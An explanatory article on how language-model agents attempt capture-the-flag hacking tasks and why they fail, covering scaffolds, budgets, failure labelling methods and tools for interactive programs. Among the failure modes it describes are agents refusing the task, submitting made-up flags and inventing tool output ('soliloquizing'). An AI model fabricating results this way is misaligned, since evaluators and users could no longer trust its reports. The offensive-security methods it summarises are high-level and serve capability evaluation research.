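# How and why language-model agents fail at capture-the-flag hacking tasks

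## How an agent attempts a capture-the-flag task

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle in which the solver attacks a prepared target to find a secret string, called the flag, and submits it. The target may be a website with a faulty login page, a program that checks a password, or a message in weak encryption. The first widely recognised CTF contest took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1996, and universities, companies and military academies now use the format for teaching, recruitment and training. In some contests, teams attack one another's systems while defending their own. Researchers who test AI mostly use the other common format, a set of stand-alone puzzles, because a program can check each answer.

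These tests now centre on agents. A language model, such as GPT or Claude, takes in text and produces more text. An agent runs such a model in a loop, where the model issues commands to a computer and reads the results. With early hacking assistants such as PentestGPT, a person had to type in the commands and relay the results (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*). Agents work alone, and the better ones solve many of the tasks researchers set them. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of that year, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 tasks. The models found a valid flag in 1,056 of 1,435 attempts.

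That leaves several hundred failures. A solve rate, the share of tasks or attempts in which the agent submitted the correct flag, shows how often agents fail but not why. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* gives this limitation as a reason for reading the logs. An agent that worked out a program's core algorithm but stalled one step short of the answer scores zero, and so does one that never managed to open the file. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) observes that these two failures call for different fixes.

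### What a task contains

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 40 tasks from four contests, specifies each task by a description, starter files and an evaluator. The description states the goal and may give a network address. The evaluator is a small program that compares the submitted string with the answer and returns only success or failure. Many tasks also have a server that the solver can reach only over the network. In one such task, which has a login page with one-time passwords, the starter files are a copy of the server's code with a dummy flag. The solver can study the copy but has to break into the running server to get the real flag. The first human team to solve the easiest Cybench task needed 2 minutes, and the first to solve the hardest needed almost 25 hours.

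Most tasks belong to one of five kinds, and organisers file the rest under "miscellaneous":

- Web: find and exploit a flaw in a website or web application.
- Reverse engineering: work out what a compiled program (a "binary") does without seeing its source code.
- Binary exploitation, or "pwn": send a running program input that makes it do something its author never intended, often by corrupting its memory.
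- Cryptography: break a weak cipher, or a careless use of a strong one.
- Forensics: search disk images, memory dumps or other recorded data for hidden information.

Language models became able to solve some of these kinds of task sooner than others. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that cryptography came first, because its puzzles are largely readable text and code. Binaries took longer, because machine code is not language in any useful sense and exploiting it takes a long interactive debugging session, which early models could not manage. The agent loop reduced both obstacles. An agent can run a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, and can try again after a wrong guess.

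### The loop

The software around the model is called its scaffold, or in some papers a harness. It supplies the prompt, the tools and any memory the agent has, and it sets the limits on the attempt. The model only writes text, so the scaffold extracts the commands from that text and runs them, normally inside an isolated Linux machine.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025, used a common version of the loop. The scaffold starts with a system message, which describes the agent's role, machine and tools, and a user message, which contains the task. The model's reply may contain hidden reasoning, visible commentary, and a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool on a particular input. The five tools were a command shell, a Python interpreter, a disassembler,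 a decompiler (which reconstructs something like source code from a binary) and a tool for submitting flags. The scaffold runs the requested tool and captures the text it returns, called the tool output. It then adds the reply and the output to the history and sends the history to the model for its next reply. If a reply contains no tool call, the scaffold inserts a message telling the model to carry on.

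The scaffold did not send the model's hidden reasoning back with the rest of the history, so by the next turn the model no longer had access to any conclusion that appeared only in that reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues write the cycle as three operations:

- Act: rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ). At step t the model takes the memory mₜ and produces a response rₜ, which includes an action aₜ.
- Execute: sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The action changes the state of the machine from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ and returns an observation oₜ, their term for tool output.
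- Update: mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The response and the observation go into the memory for the next step.

Scaffolds can update the memory in quite different ways. The simplest append everything. The 2024 Cybench agent kept only the opening prompt and the last three responses and outputs, so a password in the output of step 2 was no longer in memory by step 6 unless the model had copied it into a later response. Other scaffolds divide the work among several models. In *D-CIPHER* (2025), a planner model delegates parts of the task to executor models, and each executor returns a summary when it finishes.

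The transcript is the full log of one attempt, including the model's text, its commands and the tool output. Logs usually also contain timestamps, token counts and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*). Many transcripts in the UK AI Security Institute's study were longer than 10,000 words.

### Limits and endings

The history grows with every turn, and two limits constrain it. The first is the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can take in at once. It is measured in tokens, short pieces of text that are often only parts of words. According to Macaulay and colleagues, the first widely used models had windows of roughly 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, often too small for a whole challenge, while some models in early 2026 had windows of close to a million. The second limit is the budget, the cap on tokens, money, steps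 or time for one attempt.

An agent can use up its token budget while the context window is still mostly empty, because the scaffold resends the history at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. After 100 turns the history holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000, or about 5 million. Token limits in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running such tests, count all 5 million by default, according to the institute's *Setting Limits*. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, this agent would stop after about 70 turns.

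Studies give agents such different budgets that the failures they report are hard to compare. An attempt that failed under one study's limits might have succeeded under another's. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task in 2024. When Dubois and colleagues ran the same 40 tasks, they allowed 2.5 million tokens and set no limit on steps or time. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt at $3 of model use.

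The exit reason is the event that ends an attempt. The best case is a correct flag, though even that does not prove that the agent broke the target in the intended way. Milner and colleagues could trace only 62 to 87 per cent of recovered flags, depending on the set of tasks, to an exploit visible in the transcript. The Cybench scaffold accepted only one answer, so a wrong flag ended the attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's study did not limit submissions, so a wrong flag used only a few tokens.

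When the context window is full, Inspect ends the attempt by default. *ReAct Agent*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, describes how the scaffold can instead drop old messages or compact the history, for instance into a summary. Compaction starts by default when the input reaches 90 per cent of the window, according to another part of the documentation. The log still keeps every message, so someone reading it afterwards may see a finding that was no longer in the model's context.

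How an agent gives up also depends on the scaffold. *D-CIPHER* includes a tool that lets the model abandon the task. The UK AI Security Institute's agents had no such tool, so when a model stopped trying, the scaffold kept prompting it to continue until it ran out of tokens or context. The same behaviour therefore appears as "gave up" in one set of records and as running out of tokens or context in the other.

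Finally, the attempt can crash or stall, for example when a command opens a text editor that never returns control to the agent. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) recorded how 3,024 attempts ended when GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models from 2024 and 2025, tried contest tasks from 2017 to 2023. Of these attempts, 870 stalled in the execution environment, 1,296 hit the $3 cap, 700 ended when the agent gave up, and only 158 ended in a correct flag.

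### An invented task: Countersign

The task below, Countersign, is invented and simpler than most real ones. The description reads: "A service is listening on port 4100 of the machine called target. Capture the flag. The flag's format is flag{...}." The only starter file, `service.py`, is a copy of the service's code with the dummy flag `flag{not_this_one}`.

On each new connection, the service picks a random number, sends it in encoded form, and waits, with no time limit, for the decoded value on the same connection. It sends the flag if the answer is right; otherwise it sends the word "wrong" and closes the connection. The service encodes the number as four bytes in hexadecimal (base 16), lowest byte first. For example, 1,000 is `000003e8` in ordinary hexadecimal, so the service sends `e8030000`. Reading that string in the usual order gives 3,892,510,720.

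A successful run might go like this:

1. The agent lists the files and reads `service.py`. It notes the encoding and recognises the dummy flag as a placeholder.
2. It connects to the service with a command that stops after five seconds. The tool output is `e8030000`. When the command stops, the connection closes.
3. It decodes the string in Python, lowest byte first, and gets 1,000.
4. It connects again and sends 1000. The service answers "wrong".
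5. The agent rereads the code and sees its mistake: the second connection brought a new number, so the old answer no longer fits.
6. It writes a script that opens one connection, reads the encoded number, decodes it, sends the value back and prints whatever arrives next.
7. The script prints `flag{low_byte_first}`. The agent submits this string, the evaluator accepts it, and the attempt ends.

Even a task this small can produce every common failure mode, or recurring way that attempts go wrong. One of them involves leads, which are clues or hypotheses about how a target might be broken.

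| Failure mode | Where it would strike in Countersign |
|---|---|
| Refusing the task | Before step 1, the model declines because the request looks like a real attack. |
| Misreading tool output or following a false clue | At step 1, the agent takes the dummy flag for the real one. |
| Waiting for input | At step 2, the agent connects without a time limit. Its command waits for the service to finish, the service waits for a number, and neither moves. |
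| Failing to understand the target | At step 3, the agent reads the bytes in the wrong order and never questions the result. |
| Choosing the wrong lead | After "wrong" at step 4, the agent drops its correct reading of the code and goes looking for a memory bug. |
| Repeating the same command | Also after step 4, the agent keeps sending 1000, each time to a connection that expects a different number. |
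| Giving up | At step 5, the agent declares the service broken and stops. |
| Running out of context or budget | By step 6, the encoding rule has dropped out of the history, or the money runs out before the script works. |
| Fabricating a flag | At step 7, the agent submits a string that it made up because it looked plausible. |

One attempt can contain several of these failures, and an early one can cause later ones. An agent that gets the byte order wrong at step 3 may resend wrong answers until its budget runs out, and the exit reason will then record only that the budget ran out.

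## How researchers identify and count failures

When an agent gets the byte order wrong in Countersign and later runs out of budget, the misreading is a cause of the failure, because the agent would probably have captured the flag if it had read the bytes correctly. Running out of budget is a symptom, since it is only how the attempt ended. Published failure statistics count both causes and symptoms, so readers need to know which a given percentage refers to.

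Researchers identify and count failures in four ways. They read transcripts themselves, copy the exit reason from the log, apply fixed rules to the log, or have a language model, called an LLM judge, label or score the transcript.

### Reading transcripts by hand

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 200 transcripts of failed attempts, 40 from each of five hacking agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, models from 2024 and 2025. Two researchers independently labelled the transcripts by open coding, naming kinds of failure as they found them instead of starting with a list of categories. They then settled their disagreements by discussion, so the final labels are consistent but don't show how often the two first disagreed.

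When one error leads to another, a human reader has to decide which to count. In *AgentRx* (2026), a general study of agent failures, three annotators first marked every failed step, then picked out the critical one, defined as the earliest failure in the chain from which the agent did not recover. *PrefixGuard* (2026), in which AI agents reviewed 500 failed attempts at tasks other than CTFs, similarly did not count an error as the cause of the final failure if the agent had recovered from it.

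The main drawback of reading transcripts by hand is the time it takes. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026), raters often needed several hours per transcript at first, and a little under an hour once they knew the tasks. At an hour per transcript, having two people each read 200 transcripts would take 400 hours in total. Raters also need to know enough about security to recognise a promising step that the agent missed. Even an expert can only infer the model's understanding from what it wrote and which commands it ran.

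### Recording exit reasons

Failures are easiest to count by exit reason, because the scaffold already records one for every attempt and two people reading the same log will agree on it. *D-CIPHER* counted three exit reasons: the agent reached the maximum number of planning rounds, reached the maximum cost, or gave up.

A single exit reason can cover different problems. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), most failures on both benchmarks came from exceeding the maximum number of attempts. The researchers read those transcripts and found two patterns. In some cases, the tool for interactive commands returned its output over many rounds, and each round counted toward the limit. In others, the agent's first approach failed and it identified another vulnerability, but instead of trying to exploit it, the agent wrote irrelevant text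 on topics such as the significance of CTF competitions. A better tool might fix the first problem but would do little for the second.

Researchers can test whether a limit caused a failure by relaxing it and running the task again. Benkraouda and colleagues did this with reverse-engineering tasks, using models from 2025 and 2026. Of 852 failed attempts, half had ended when the budget ran out and a quarter when the agent gave up. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 led to success in 14 per cent of 28 out-of-budget failures by Claude Opus 4.7 and 10 per cent of 29 by GPT-5. Prompting GPT-5.3 Codex to persist led to success in 10 to 15 per cent of its failures. Many of the remaining attempts failed for a different reason, as when Codex no longer gave up but reached the limit on planning rounds.

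This is fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that most of those exit reasons were symptoms rather than causes of failure. An extra $2 is a modest increase, and a much larger budget might have led to more solved tasks. But each figure comes from one attempt per task, and a second attempt with the same settings would probably have solved a few of the tasks too, so the limits may have caused even fewer of the failures.

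### Fixed rules over the log

Benkraouda and colleagues used rules, small programs that search the log for a defined pattern, to check which stages of reverse engineering an agent had reached. Each rule marks a stage as reached or not reached, or gives no verdict. For instance, if the agent never ran a disassembler or decompiler, the rule marks the stage of mapping the binary's structure as not reached. The rules search for tool names as whole words in the commands that the agent executed, so they don't count a tool's name inside a file name or a plan to use the tool. A reverse engineer with eight years' experience checked 60 verdicts from 15 attempts and found no errors.

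Rules can also count behaviour. For example, a rule might label an attempt "tunnel vision" if the agent ran the same command many times in a row. The label is repeatable, but it depends on the threshold the researcher chose and doesn't show why the agent kept going. Rules are weakest at determining whether an agent understood something. An agent that understood an algorithm may have run the same commands as one that only displayed it on the screen, so Benkraouda and colleagues passed questions about understanding to a judge.

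Comparing rule-based counts between successes and failures can also mislead. A pattern may be more common in failures only because both the pattern and failure are more common on hard tasks. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an example from software engineering, Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 transcripts. Other studies had widely reported that longer attempts fail more often, but when Mehtiyev and Assunção controlled for task difficulty, longer attempts failed less often.

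### LLM judges

An LLM judge can read a transcript in minutes and can, in principle, interpret what the agent did, but researchers can't easily tell when to trust its judgments.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, tested how well language models diagnose failures with a known cause. They took successful transcripts from web-browsing and software tasks and introduced a fault that made each attempt fail, such as a needless loop or a premature stop. The resulting 303 transcripts were spread roughly evenly over ten types of failure. Given each transcript and the list of types, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 identified the right type in 18 to 21 per cent of cases, compared with about 10 per cent for a single random guess. They found the exact step of the failure in only 2 to 4 per cent. A more elaborate system, which checked for each type separately before choosing among the candidates,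 identified the right type in 42 to 46 per cent.

Artificial faults may be harder or easier to spot than natural ones. The two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer one did no better when each worked as a plain judge. Bi and colleagues attribute the errors partly to a tendency to confuse symptoms with causes.

Judges seem to do better on narrow questions. Benkraouda and colleagues asked their judge only whether the agent had reached particular stages of understanding. They did not tell it whether the attempt had succeeded, so it could not reason backwards from a captured flag, and it had to quote the transcript for every stage it credited. The judge agreed with the human expert on 53 of 60 decisions and was stricter than the expert in six of the seven disagreements.

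### CTFJudge

The best-known set of labels for why CTF attempts fail comes from *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system of three agents called CTFJudge. The first agent turns an expert's written solution into a numbered list of steps, and the second does the same for the transcript of the agent's attempt. The third compares the two lists. If the attempt failed, it also gives the main reason and a set of keywords, and assigns each keyword to one of 21 predefined categories, so one attempt can receive several labels.

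The third agent also scores six skills from 0 to 1: understanding the vulnerability, reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), exploitation method, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The CTF Competency Index (CCI) is the weighted sum of these scores, CCI = Σ wᵢFᵢ, where Fᵢ is the score for skill i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Shao and colleagues weighted the six skills equally, so their index is the average of the six scores.

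Researchers ran seven models from 2025 on 50 tasks with the *D-CIPHER* scaffold. The models succeeded in 143 of the 350 model-task pairs and failed in the other 207.

| Model | Solved | Failed | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38 | 12 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 18 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 26 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 30 | 14% |
| Qwen3 235B | 14 | 36 | 17% |
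| DeepSeek V3 | 11 | 39 | 19% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 46 | 22% |

The most frequent label was "Knowledge or Domain Expertise Gap", followed by "Exploit Development Failure" and "Insufficient Reconnaissance". Poor delegation between agents and faults in the environment were in the lowest quarter. The text of the paper gives this ranking without percentages. The three weakest models account for 121 of the 207 failures, so the ranking describes them more than Claude Sonnet 4, which had low counts in every category.

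Shao and colleagues do not report comparing the judge's labels with human readings of the same failures. They ran the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a low temperature, which reduces random variation in its answers. This makes the labels more repeatable but does not ensure that they are correct.

The judge's scores are also hard to reconcile with its labels. It gave successful and failed attempts similar scores for reconnaissance and understanding of the vulnerability, but scored failed attempts much lower on exploitation method, efficiency and adaptability. If these scores are accurate, "Insufficient Reconnaissance" is a doubtful explanation of why agents failed. The label may instead describe a general difference between agents and the experts whose solutions served as the reference.

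One of the paper's case studies shows how a careful diagnosis can add detail to a score of zero. The task was to turn a file of numbers into a QR code and scan it. DeepSeek V3 worked out that the numbers formed an image and wrote a program to draw it, then tried two scanning tools, neither of which worked in the restricted environment. CTFJudge gave the attempt 0.75 for every skill, and Shao and colleagues attribute the failure to the environment. That seems right, but we can't judge from one case how often the other labels are right.

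### DeepRed

Al-Kaswan and colleagues did compare their judge with people, though on a different question. Their benchmark, DeepRed, measures how far an agent got. In each of its ten tasks, the agent attacks a complete virtual machine over a private network. It works from a second machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. Typically, the agent must break in through a website and then gain administrator rights.

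Al-Kaswan and colleagues used a published solution to each task to derive a list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or obtaining a first shell. The score is the share of checkpoints the agent reached, whatever tools it used. This gives credit for partial progress, but an agent could lose points if it found a valid route missing from the published solution. The researchers saw no such case in the transcripts they read.

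The researchers collected 60 transcripts to test whether people could apply the checkpoints consistently. The transcripts recorded two attempts at each task by Grok Code Fast 1, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Claude Haiku 4.5. Two of four raters labelled each transcript. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The correction for chance matters when most checkpoints fail. Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two raters each pass 20 per cent of checkpoints. They would agree by chance 0.2² + 0.8² = 68 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 90 per cent of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. The figure of 53 out of 60 for the reverse-engineering judge is not corrected for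 chance.

Transcripts were often too long to judge directly, so one model summarised each log and another judged the summary. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tried twelve pairings and measured the average kappa between each pairing and the human raters:

| Summary written by | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Judged by Grok 4.1 Fast | Judged by GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
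| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.11 |

Every judge that worked from Grok's summaries agreed with the humans less often than chance would predict. Yet Grok was one of the best judges when it worked from Gemini's summaries. The problem must therefore be largely in the summaries, which can drop or distort evidence before the judge sees it. CTFJudge also works from summaries, and nobody has published a similar test of its summaries. Even the best result, 0.72, is probably slightly too high, because it was picked from twelve results on the same set of human labels.

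In the main experiment, Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave ten models three attempts at each task, with a limit of 60 steps. The models were mostly cheap ones from 2025, because the researchers excluded any that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching 35 per cent of the checkpoints on average. MiniMax-M1 came second with 22 per cent, and Nemotron-3 Nano came last with 5 per cent. These scores are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

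Checkpoints locate a failure without explaining it. For explanations, Al-Kaswan and colleagues relied on what they had noticed while reading transcripts, and they did not count these observations:

- Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost.
- Some gave up early. Others repeated a failing command or started over several times.
- Some got into the target as an ordinary user and searched for the flag without first gaining administrator rights.
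- Agents rarely saved intermediate results, although files on the attacking machine lasted for the whole attempt, and so they redid many steps.

DeepRed concluded that agents had more trouble combining observations over many steps and revising failed plans than with basic tool use or knowledge of the Kali tools. CTFJudge ranked knowledge gaps first. The two findings may not conflict, since an agent can know how to use a tool without knowing the mathematics behind a cipher. The studies also used different models and tasks, and CTFJudge could only assign labels from 21 categories, while DeepRed's raters could describe whatever they noticed.

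### One transcript, several labels

The four methods can disagree even about a single attempt. Here is an invented failure on Countersign:

1. The agent reads `service.py` and recognises the dummy flag as a placeholder.
2. It connects without a time limit, and the command hangs until the scaffold stops it. From then on the agent sets a time limit.
3. It connects again, receives an encoded number, and reads the bytes in the wrong order.
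4. It writes a script that opens one connection, decodes the number in the same wrong way and sends the result. The service answers "wrong".
5. It blames a slow connection and runs the unchanged script 25 more times.
6. The budget runs out. The agent has submitted nothing.

| Method | Label |
|---|---|
| Hand reading, counting the first mistake | Waiting for input (step 2) |
| Hand reading, counting the earliest mistake without recovery | Failing to understand the target (step 3) |
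| Exit reason | Budget spent |
| Fixed rule: same command more than ten times | Repeating the same command |
| LLM judge, several labels allowed | Perhaps "Knowledge or Domain Expertise Gap" and "Exploit Development Failure" |
| Checkpoints: read the code, receive a number, decode it, answer on the same connection, get the flag | 3 of 5 reached, no cause given |

Most of these labels are defensible. The first is the weakest, because the agent recovered from the hanging command. But Bi and colleagues note that a widely used set of labelled failures generally marks the first mistake, while their own system looks for the "decisive" error, the one that best explains the outcome. A reader looking for the decisive error here might even choose step 5, because the word "wrong" gave the agent every reason to reread the code.

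Suppose that 100 attempts fail in this way. A table of exit reasons would attribute all of them to the budget and none to misunderstanding. A table based on the earliest unrecovered mistake would do the reverse. Averaging the two tables would suggest that half the attempts failed for each reason, although all 100 failed in the same way. Each of the judge's two labels would apply to 100 per cent of the failures but make up only 50 per cent of the labels. As a partial remedy, *AgentAtlas* (2026) proposes recording the kind of mistake and its impact in separate fields, so that neither displaces the other.

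Studies also differ in whether they report a cause of failure as a share of all tasks or of failed tasks alone. *D-CIPHER* counts solved tasks in the total when it reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, hit the cost limit on 63 per cent of cryptography tasks. Lee and colleagues report that 45 per cent of failed attempts hit the limit, which is 43 per cent of all their attempts. The two figures are close only because their agents failed nearly every time. If an agent solved 80 per cent of its tasks and hit the cost limit on half of the rest, the figure would be 10 per cent of all tasks but 50 per cent of failed ones.

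The figures also depend on the tasks, models and scaffolds studied. On short web tasks, Deng and colleagues attributed 68 per cent of failures to gaps in tools and knowledge, but on a network of five machines they attributed 79 per cent to planning and memory problems. In the study by Benkraouda and colleagues, Codex gave up in 98 per cent of its failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of budget in 95 per cent of its failures. Lee and colleagues found that the cost limit ended 58 per cent of failed attempts with one scaffold and 34 per cent with another.

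Percentages are still useful within a study that gives different models the same tasks and limits and labels all the transcripts the same way. To compare failures across studies, someone would have to relabel the transcripts under a single scheme. Other researchers can do this for DeepRed, at least, because Al-Kaswan and colleagues have released their logs.

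## Programs that wait for input

The failed Countersign attempt first went wrong when the agent connected to the service and its command hung. This happened because a simple command tool starts a program, waits for it to end and then returns the text it printed. That works for a program that lists files and exits. An interactive program prints something, waits for a reply and then continues, so it may never end on its own.

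CTF tasks often require programs that wait for input. To exploit a faulty binary, solvers often run it in a debugger such as GDB, which pauses the binary at a chosen point (a breakpoint) and waits for commands to inspect its memory or let it continue. They often communicate with network services through netcat, a small program that passes text between the user and a server. They log in to other machines with ssh, which may ask for a password and then opens a shell that waits for commands. Password prompts usually read from the terminal rather than the program's standard input, so an agent can't simply pipe the password into the command.

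### What happens when nobody replies

The outcome depends on what the scaffold connects to the program's input. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 158 commands that normally stop for a reply, such as a confirmation or a passphrase, without supplying one. It tested each command with up to three set-ups: a closed input, where a program that tried to read could detect at once that nothing would come; an open pipe to which nobody wrote; and a simulated terminal at which nobody typed.

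| Outcome | Closed input | Open pipe | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung until stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Ended with an error | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Reported success but skipped the requested action | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted without the usual confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Worked normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |
| Commands tested | 156 | 157 | 125 |

With a terminal, nearly every command hung. Closing the input prevented most hangs, but 18 commands then reported success without doing what the user requested. For example, `rm -i`, which prompts for confirmation before deleting a file, deleted nothing. Another 12 commands proceeded without prompting; `ssh-keygen`, for instance, created a login key with an empty passphrase. These errors may be worse than a hang, because a hang at least shows the agent that something is wrong.

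### The same problem on Countersign

Suppose the agent runs `nc target 4100` to connect to a service with netcat. The service sends `e8030000` and waits for a number. Netcat waits for someone to type one, and the command tool waits for netcat to end. The model can't type the number, because it doesn't get another turn until the tool returns.

A time limit ends this deadlock but also ends the connection. For example, the tool might stop netcat after 30 seconds and return `e8030000`. Even if the agent correctly decodes this as 1,000, the service will pick a different number for the next connection. Stopping a debugger also ends the paused program, and the memory addresses that the agent has just read may change in the next run. Some programs hold back their output until they finish, so the tool would return nothing if it stopped them early. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*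 (2026) solved this last problem by running commands in a simulated terminal.

A terminal that stays open between turns preserves the connection, but text can then reach the wrong program. If the agent sends `nc target 4100` and `ls` together, expecting the shell to run both, netcat is still running when the second line arrives. Netcat passes `ls` to the service, which treats it as the answer, replies "wrong" and closes the connection.

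The agent could instead put its answer in the command, with `echo 1000 | nc target 4100`, but then it has to choose the answer before it sees the number. The script in the successful run avoided this by reading the number and calculating the answer on one connection. The agent could write that script because `service.py` showed exactly what the service would send. If the service followed a correct answer with an unexpected question, the script would have no reply ready. The agent could read the question in the output, extend the script and reconnect, but this wouldn't help if each connection brought a new question that took some thought to answer.

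### EnIGMA

Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 with EnIGMA, a scaffold that has special tools for debugging and for connecting to servers. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), which reuses these tools, lists their commands. `connect_start` opens a connection to a server, `connect_sendline` sends a line over it, and `debug_add_breakpoint` adds a breakpoint to a debugging session. The session stays open beside the main shell while the model takes its next turn. On Countersign, the agent could open a connection, read `e8030000`, decode it with Python in the main shell and send 1000 over the original connection. (EnIGMA's developers also described a different failure, soliloquizing, in which the model makes up the tool output itself.)

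*D-CIPHER* compares EnIGMA's solve rates with those of two scaffolds that had no interactive tools: an earlier baseline agent from New York University (NYU) and D-CIPHER itself. The paper tests D-CIPHER with and without its "auto-prompter", an extra agent that explores the task and then writes the opening prompt. The benchmarks were Cybench, NYU CTF Bench (200 university-level tasks) and a set of 50 tasks from the training site HackTheBox. All the results below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

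| Scaffold | Interactive tools | NYU CTF Bench | NYU binary exploitation only | Cybench | HackTheBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU baseline | No | 13.0% | 7.7% | 15.0% | 38.0% |
| EnIGMA | Yes | 13.5% | 18.0% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| D-CIPHER | No | 19.0% | 12.8% | 22.5% | 44.0% |
| D-CIPHER without auto-prompter | No | 22.0% | 28.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |

EnIGMA solved about seven of the 38 binary exploitation tasks, and the baseline solved about three. One would expect a debugger and a live connection to help most in this category, but the difference is only a few tasks. Removing D-CIPHER's auto-prompter produced a larger gain, from about five tasks to about eleven, without adding any interactive tools. EnIGMA barely beat the baseline on NYU CTF Bench as a whole and did worse than the baseline on HackTheBox, where all the tasks were cryptography or reverse engineering.

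The comparison is also not quite fair to EnIGMA. The D-CIPHER paper took EnIGMA's overall solve rates from the original paper but reran the baseline to include recent model updates. But EnIGMA also had advantages besides interactive sessions. With both systems using GPT-4o, it solved a cryptography task that D-CIPHER failed, and the D-CIPHER paper credits EnIGMA's tools for reading and editing long files. These results therefore don't show how much the debugger and connection tools contributed.

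Other researchers soon matched or beat EnIGMA's results with simpler tools. EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, a high-school-level benchmark. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) banned interactive programs and solved 81 of 85, using GPT-4o to act and o1-preview to plan. They gave the agent five attempts per task and left out 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. Even if all 72 of EnIGMA's successes were among those 85 tasks, its success rate would be only 85 per cent, compared with their 95. Their agent solved just three fewer tasks when they cut the time limit for each command from five minutes to ten seconds. But only one of the 85 tasks was binary exploitation, so this benchmark provides little evidence about live debugging.

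Better training also raised solve rates with EnIGMA's own tools. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated CTF transcripts and tested them in a faster version of EnIGMA. Training raised Qwen3-32B's solve rate from 5 to 17.5 per cent on Cybench and from 4.7 to 13.5 per cent on NYU CTF Bench. The training transcripts followed EnIGMA's format, so the model may have learned to use the tools better as well as to solve the tasks. By 2026, Milner and colleagues' agents found a valid flag in most attempts, so EnIGMA's solve rates are now mainly of historical interest.

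### CTFAgent

An agent can run out of turns while interacting with a program through an open session. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* describes CTFAgent, which has one tool to open a netcat session, another to send a line and a third to close the session. After sending each line, the agent immediately receives whatever the server has sent back. But each exchange uses one of the 30 rounds allowed for the task, so a service that sends 30 short questions would exhaust the limit even if the agent answered them all correctly.

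With GPT-4 Turbo, CTFAgent hit the round limit in 23 of 28 failures on InterCode-CTF and in 79 of 182 on NYU CTF Bench. The researchers blamed both the many rounds of interactive output and the agent's drift into irrelevant text, but didn't count the failures from each cause.

They also tested CTFAgent without its improved environment. The number of solved tasks fell from 73 to 61 on InterCode-CTF and from 18 to 8 on NYU CTF Bench. The loss of interactive sessions probably accounts for only part of the difference, because the researchers also removed a better decompiler and a set of hints about using tools. Of the net loss of 22 tasks, 12 were in reverse engineering and forensics, where solvers mostly work on files, and only 3 were in binary exploitation.

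### Comparing the remedies

If the agent can predict what the program will send, a script is usually the best choice. Lee and colleagues describe a solution to `target_practice`, a binary exploitation task whose program reads a memory address and runs the code stored there. The binary already contained a function that prints the flag, so the solver found its address and wrote a short script with pwntools, a Python library for writing exploits. The script connected, waited for the prompt to avoid sending its input too early, then sent the address and received the flag.

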